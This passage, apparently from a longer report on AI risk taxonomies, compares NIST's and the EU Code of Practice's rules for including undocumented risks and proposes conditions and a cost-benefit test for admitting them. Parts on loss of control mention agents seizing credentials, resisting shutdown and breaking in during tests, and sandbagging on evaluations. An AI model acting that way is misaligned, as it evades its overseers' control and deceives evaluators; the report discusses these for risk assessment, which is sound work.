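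Critics can also object that an imaginative analyst can invent endless plausible stories. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A story with six steps, each with a 70% chance given that the earlier steps have happened, has only about a 12% chance of happening. But a category covers every route to the same harm, and with ten independent routes like this one, the chance that at least one occurs is about 71%. Refuting one version of the production web therefore does not refute gradual loss of control, but ten versions that depend on the same doubtful step do not make it much more likely than one does.

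The number of scenarios is less of a problem for coverage than it seems, because similar ones merge. La Malfa and colleagues needed only 15 categories for thousands of scenarios. Setting priorities is harder. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites one work that recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence a significant research priority and another that favors directing the resources to less powerful systems. A coherent scenario can support either position, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

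Shared blind spots are the most serious difficulty because adding more analysts may not remove them. A second language model rated the workplace scenarios 1.28 out of 5 for rarity, while workers rated them 3.00. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model was recognising patterns from its training text, and ask whether some workplace risks are too new for this method to find. Generated scenarios may therefore emphasise the same harms as the literature they are meant to supplement.

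Literature reviews can also pick up categories that came from threat modelling, so the two sources are not always independent. In December 2025, for example, the MIT AI Risk Repository added Chin's paper, which models pathways to six catastrophic risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control.

Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by analysing the same system separately. Suppose one finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about 60% of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together they have listed 36, so about four are still missing.

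The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training will find the same obvious hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. For the payment system, pairing a team of software engineers with a team of shopkeepers and fraud investigators would give a better estimate than using two teams of engineers.

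## Writing an inclusion rule for risks not yet documented

Threat modelling usually produces more candidate risks than anyone has time to test, so a taxonomy builder needs a rule for which anticipated risks to include. Ideally, two people applying the rule separately would end up with the same list. Official documents in the United States and the European Union each contain such a rule, but they treat limited evidence in opposite ways.

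### The American and European rules

In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use systems such as chatbots and image generators. NIST limits the profile to "risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base" and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems".

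None of the profile's 12 categories covers loss of control. They include confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, environmental damage, abusive imagery and help with cyberattacks.

NIST's 12 categories include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though its inclusion rule appears to admit only documented risks. The entry begins "In the future" and reports that language models' answers about planning a biological attack gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". The evidence base for this category therefore includes studies that tested for a danger and found little of it.

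Similar evidence existed for loss of control. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did badly on a test of whether it could copy itself and gather resources without help. The rule doesn't explain why a negative result was enough for weapons but not for loss of control, so someone proposing a new category can't tell what evidence it would need.

In a footnote, NIST describes the danger of correlated failure, in which many organisations fail together because they rely on the same model. Its examples are employers and lenders. The closest category is "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", and a reader who saw only that name would probably think of discrimination before payment outages.

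The European rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can voluntarily follow to meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in 2025. The relevant chapter, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed to be about 5 to 15 companies.

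These companies have to identify risks by a set process. They list risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They can use literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with lay people, and they also have to consider near misses. They then write scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity.

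Whatever the process turns up, four risks are always on the list, as CSET also notes in its summary:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requiring companies to consider specific types of risk went beyond their existing practice. The EU chapter justifies this approach with the precautionary principle, which it describes as most important where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Companies are also expected to extrapolate from the pace of AI adoption and research. The EU therefore treats missing data as a reason to look harder at a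 risk, whereas NIST treats it as a reason to leave the risk out.

The difference is partly due to the readers. A hospital that buys a chatbot can do little about loss of control, but it can check whether the chatbot invents drug doses. A company training one of the world's most capable models can do something about both.

The EU rule also excludes a lot, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A scoring program that wrongly accuses immigrants of benefit fraud would normally fail the first condition, even if it has harmed many families. Other parts of the AI Act deal with such programs, so the gap matters mainly to someone who uses the chapter's list as a general taxonomy.

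### How the two rules change over time

NIST says future versions of the profile may add risks as evidence appears, but gives no date. Its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* lists the profile's release in July 2024 and then, in April 2026, a concept note for a separate profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

NIST is also revising the parent document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction doesn't cover the profile, though the profile has categories for information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

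NIST has addressed some newer risks in documents other than the 2024 list, so a builder who relies on that list alone would miss them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two US security agencies issued voluntary practices for AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harms from unintended actions as well as from misuse and malfunction. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order told US agencies to use for AI.)

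In the EU, companies have to reassess their own risk frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. They have to consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months, and record every change. Changing the chapter's four fixed risks requires a revision of the code, which only the Commission can arrange. The code's drafters recommended reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development.

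### The case for admitting only documented harms

The best argument for a documented-only rule is that other people can check the result. The Dutch benefits case involves a named agency, a known period and thousands of affected families, so two reviewers who apply the rule will almost certainly both include it. The same reviewers may disagree about whether an AI system could one day escape its operator's control, because they trust different people.

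Documentation shows at most that a harm happened somewhere, not that the product under review could cause it. Li and colleagues sometimes had to guess whether anyone had been harmed at all. Before anyone is harmed, researchers can check parts of an anticipated risk by testing whether a model has the capability that the risk depends on.

The rule also makes the builder wait until someone has been harmed. Waiting does little damage if the harm is small and easy to reverse, since other magazines can prepare once one has had its submission queue flooded. It may do a great deal of damage if the first case is also the worst.

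Another argument is about fairness. People who have lost their benefits or had their faces put into pornography need help now, and they often have less influence than the people who write about distant dangers. A list that gives equal space to current harms and distant dangers can make the current harms look less urgent than they are.

This is a good reason to put documented harms first and give them most of the budget. It is a weaker reason to leave out anticipated risks, because those risks will harm people later, and they may well be the same people. Making even one company test its model for false legal citations in 2021 would have helped the clients whose lawyers later relied on such citations.

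Supporters of the rule also worry about speculation. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar observed that vivid thought experiments make the dangers of very advanced AI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. The point is fair, and it applies to taxonomies because a reviewer who counts published scenarios will favor risks that make good stories.

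Lobbying could make this worse. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe a common criticism that talk of extinction serves technology companies. A company whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants might well prefer regulators to spend their time on a disaster that may never happen.

Companies can exploit a documented-only rule too. They are often the only ones who could document a dangerous flaw found in testing, and under this rule they can keep the category off the list by not publishing what they found. Evidence doesn't protect a category from politics either. Researchers have documented biased decisions and the energy use of data centres for years, yet the White House still told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its framework. Publishing the reason for every addition and removal protects against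 lobbying better than the choice of rule does, because outsiders can then see who changed what.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The remaining argument is that attention is limited, so every speculative entry takes some away from a real one. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

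Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be, though not every study used all three ratings.

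In the largest study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equal in impact. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it.

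One result points the other way. In the second study, with 3,000 participants, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published P value, runs from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. However, the second study differed in that each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and half the participants were British.

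The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They don't measure the effect of years of such coverage, or how officials divide a budget. A regulator equally concerned about two problems may have only enough inspectors for one.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone building a taxonomy for the general public could therefore reasonably begin with documented harms, but engineers who test unreleased models need the whole list, including risks not yet documented.

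### Six conditions for an anticipated risk

A workable rule has to let in risks that have hurt nobody yet without letting in every good story. The following procedure asks whoever proposes a category to meet six conditions:

1. State the mechanism. Write down the chain from the AI system to the damage, including who or what starts it and what each step requires.
2. Give evidence of a precursor, meaning an event or test result that makes a doubtful step in the chain more believable.
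3. Describe a route to exposure. Name the people who could be harmed and the present or planned use of AI that would put them at risk.
4. Name an observation that would count against the risk, and someone who could make it.
5. Label the evidence, with the system and the date.
6. Set a review date and a condition for removing the category.

An accident in another technology can count as a precursor if the same mechanism was at work, but a published argument cannot, even if ten papers repeat it. In 2022, researchers at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported a precursor for AI-assisted weapon development. They had told a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. This made it more believable that AI could help find toxic molecules, but not that it could help with the other steps.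 NIST points out that making and using such an agent still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure.

The exposure condition makes an organisation's list of risks depend on how it uses AI. For example, a benefits office whose program can only print a score for a caseworker to read can leave out loss of control, but a software company that gives AI agents passwords and unsupervised internet access cannot, even if both started from the same published taxonomy.

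Proposers will probably find the fourth condition the hardest. For weapons, the observation could come from a controlled comparison in which people who have the model make no more progress than people who have a search engine. Researchers call any extra progress "uplift". The studies that NIST cited in 2024 found little uplift, but they tested the models of that time, and results for old models are weak evidence about newer ones. NIST is still working out how to run such comparisons, and in November 2026 it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* as a draft for public comment.

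A reassuring test result is harder to interpret for loss of control. The EU chapter warns that a model may detect that it is being evaluated and perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model that hid its abilities would produce the same result as one that lacked them. Evaluators therefore have to check for sandbagging, and even then a clean result should lower the estimated risk but not rule it out.

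Three labels are enough to describe the evidence behind most entries: "harm observed in use", "observed in tests" and "observed in another technology". Different steps in one chain can have different labels. If a proposal meets every condition except the one on precursors, the builder can put it on a published watch list, labelled "argued only", with a review date but no tests. The main drawback of this procedure is that a danger with no precedent at all would stay on the watch list until something resembling it happened.

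The builder can remove a category if evaluators make the named observation with current systems at two reviews in a row, or if nobody is exposed to the risk any more. Years without a recorded incident should not be enough, because incident databases miss too much. The builder should log each removal so that a later team can reverse it.

Here is how the conditions apply to two candidates:

| Condition | Correlated failure of a shared model | Loss of control |
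|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A faulty update makes one supplier's model fail at every firm that uses it | An agent gets passwords or computing power outside its operator's systems and keeps running when the operator tries to stop it |
| Precursor | The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 | Break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026 |
| Route to exposure | Customers of payment firms whose backup depends on the same model | Anyone who depends on systems that an unsupervised agent can reach |
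| Observation against it | In a drill, firms switch off the shared model and payments continue | Outside evaluators repeatedly fail to get agents, with safeguards off, to keep running after a shutdown order |
| Evidence label | Observed in another technology, 2024 | Unauthorised access observed in tests, 2026; permanent loss of control argued only |
| Review and removal | Every 12 months; remove if drills succeed at two reviews in a row | Every 12 months and after any new break-in; remove if evaluators fail at two reviews in a row and find no sandbagging |

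Loss of control needs two labels because a reader who saw only "observed in tests" might think researchers had watched an AI system permanently escape human control.

### Five candidates under four simpler rules

Most taxonomies use something simpler than six conditions. The table compares four rules, each with a definition strict enough to give an answer:

- A documented-only rule admits a risk if someone has recorded the harm and an AI system caused it.
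- A meta-review admits it if earlier frameworks list it. The MIT taxonomy stands in for those frameworks here.
- An expert threshold admits it if the 2026 panel of 272 experts gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations.
- A threat model admits it if an analyst can trace a believable chain to the harm.

| Candidate | Documented-only | Meta-review | Expert threshold | Threat model |
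|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefit denials | In: the Dutch case | In, under discrimination | Out | In, if the analyst counts claimants' losses |
| Deepfake fraud | In: many recorded cases | In, under fraud and scams | Out | In |
| Correlated failure of a shared model | Out until a shared AI model causes an outage | No entry of its own | Not rated | In |
| AI-assisted weapon development | Out: a test result is not a harm | In, in the same subdomain as cyberattacks | In, at 12% | In, though outsiders can't check many of the steps |
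| Loss of control | Out: people could still stop the agents of 2026 | In, mainly under AI pursuing its own goals | Out | In, though the later steps rest on argument |

The expert threshold leaves out the two harms with the most victims on record because it is based only on the chance of a catastrophe, not steady damage. The result also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A 5% threshold would include every risk on the panel's list. Using the estimates that assume no new mitigations would add AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%. Correlated failure would be left out at any threshold because it was not on the list.

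The meta-review passes this test for four of the five candidates. It fails on the fifth in a way that a review of other people's categories can't fix.

Only the threat model includes all five, but it would also include thousands of other chains. Analysts who start from an attacker may also overlook biased denials, since the officials who stopped the Dutch payments believed they were preventing fraud.

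All five candidates can enter a general taxonomy under the six conditions, but with different labels. Benefit denials and deepfake fraud have caused harm in actual use. The evidence for correlated failure comes from another technology, and the evidence for the other two comes from tests. A smaller taxonomy would exclude some of the five based on exposure. For example, a bank's list would need deepfake fraud and correlated failure but could leave weapon development to the model's supplier.

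### When a category is worth its cost

Meeting the conditions makes a risk eligible, but someone still has to pay to watch it. A builder can compare that cost with the damage that early attention would prevent, and admit the category if

*probability × loss × share avoidable by early attention > cost of tracking*

The probability is the chance that the harm occurs before the category's funding runs out, and the loss is the damage if it does. The third term matters because tracking a risk rarely prevents all the damage, and some of the damage would have been prevented even without tracking.

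Suppose a risk has a 2% chance of happening within five years and would cause a loss of $100 million. Early attention would avoid 10% of the loss, and tracking the risk costs $100,000. The expected saving is 0.02 × $100 million × 0.10 = $200,000, twice the cost, so the rule includes the risk.

With these figures, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.10), or 1%. Anyone who believes that the chance is higher should want the category, and anyone who believes that it is lower should not. Now suppose that five experts give these estimates:

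| Expert | Probability | Expected saving | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1 | No |
| B | 0.4% | 0.4 | No |
| C | 0.5% | 0.5 | No |
| D | 3% | 3 | Yes |
| E | 6% | 6 | Yes |
| Mean of the five | 2% | 2 | Yes |
| Median of the five | 0.5% | 0.5 | No |

Three of the five experts would reject the category, as would a builder who used the median, but a builder who used the mean would accept it. The formula gives some reason to prefer the mean, because it uses the overall chance of the harm, which is the average of the experts' estimates if each expert is equally likely to be right.

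The drawback is that one expert can decide the outcome. Without expert E, the mean falls to exactly 1% and the saving only equals the cost. The builder would want to know whether E has a good record on similar questions or worries more than the others.

A builder who is unsure which average to use can consider a cheaper form of tracking, such as a watch list. Suppose a watch-list entry costs 0.1 and would avoid 4% of the loss, because somebody would at least notice the early signs. At the median probability it saves 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 0.2, twice its cost, and at the mean it saves 0.8. The full entry is still better at the mean, with a net gain of 1 against 0.7, but it loses money at the median, while the watch-list entry is worthwhile at both.

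It may also be worth settling the disagreement. Experts D and E average 4.5%, and the other three average about 0.33%. If the builder could find out which group was right, they would track the risk only when D and E were right, which has a 40% chance if all five experts are equally credible. The net gain in that case is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, for an average gain of 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. Tracking the risk without knowing gives an average gain of 1, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.4 units, or $40,000. This is a practical reason to require a named observation before admitting a category, because the builder then knows what such a test would have to look for.

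The other inputs are just as uncertain as the probability, which gets most of the attention. If early attention still costs 1 but avoids 4% of the loss instead of 10%, the saving at a 2% probability falls from 2 to 0.8. That is less than the cost, so the answer changes again. Experts in a risk often know little about how much of the loss early attention would avoid. The people who would have to act on the warning, such as a payment firm's operations staff, may know more.

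Very large losses cause a different problem. If the loss were 10 million units, a probability of one in a million would be enough to justify a cost of 1. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so the formula would admit almost any story that ends in a large enough disaster. The six conditions therefore have to come before the arithmetic. Someone can assign any loss to an invented catastrophe, but it still needs a precursor, a route to exposure and an observation that would count against it.

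Documented harms usually score high in the same calculation. Suppose biased benefit denials are certain to occur during the five years and cause a loss of 30 units, 20% of which is avoidable. The expected saving is 1 × 30 × 0.20 = 6, three times the saving from the anticipated risk. If the auditor can include only one entry, it should be the benefit denials.

A fixed budget therefore creates the competition for attention that critics of speculative risks describe, regardless of how people feel after reading headlines. Anyone with money for ten categories should rank the candidates by expected saving per unit of cost and fund the top ten. An anticipated risk then displaces a documented harm only if including it is expected to save more for the same money.

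Money is a poor measure of some losses, though. Losing $9,000 in benefits can make a family lose its home, while the same loss would barely affect a bank. The builder can count losses to people with few savings at, say, three times their cash value, which would raise the saving for the benefit denials from 6 to 18. This weight is a moral judgement, so it needs to appear next to the ranking, where people who disagree can substitute their own.
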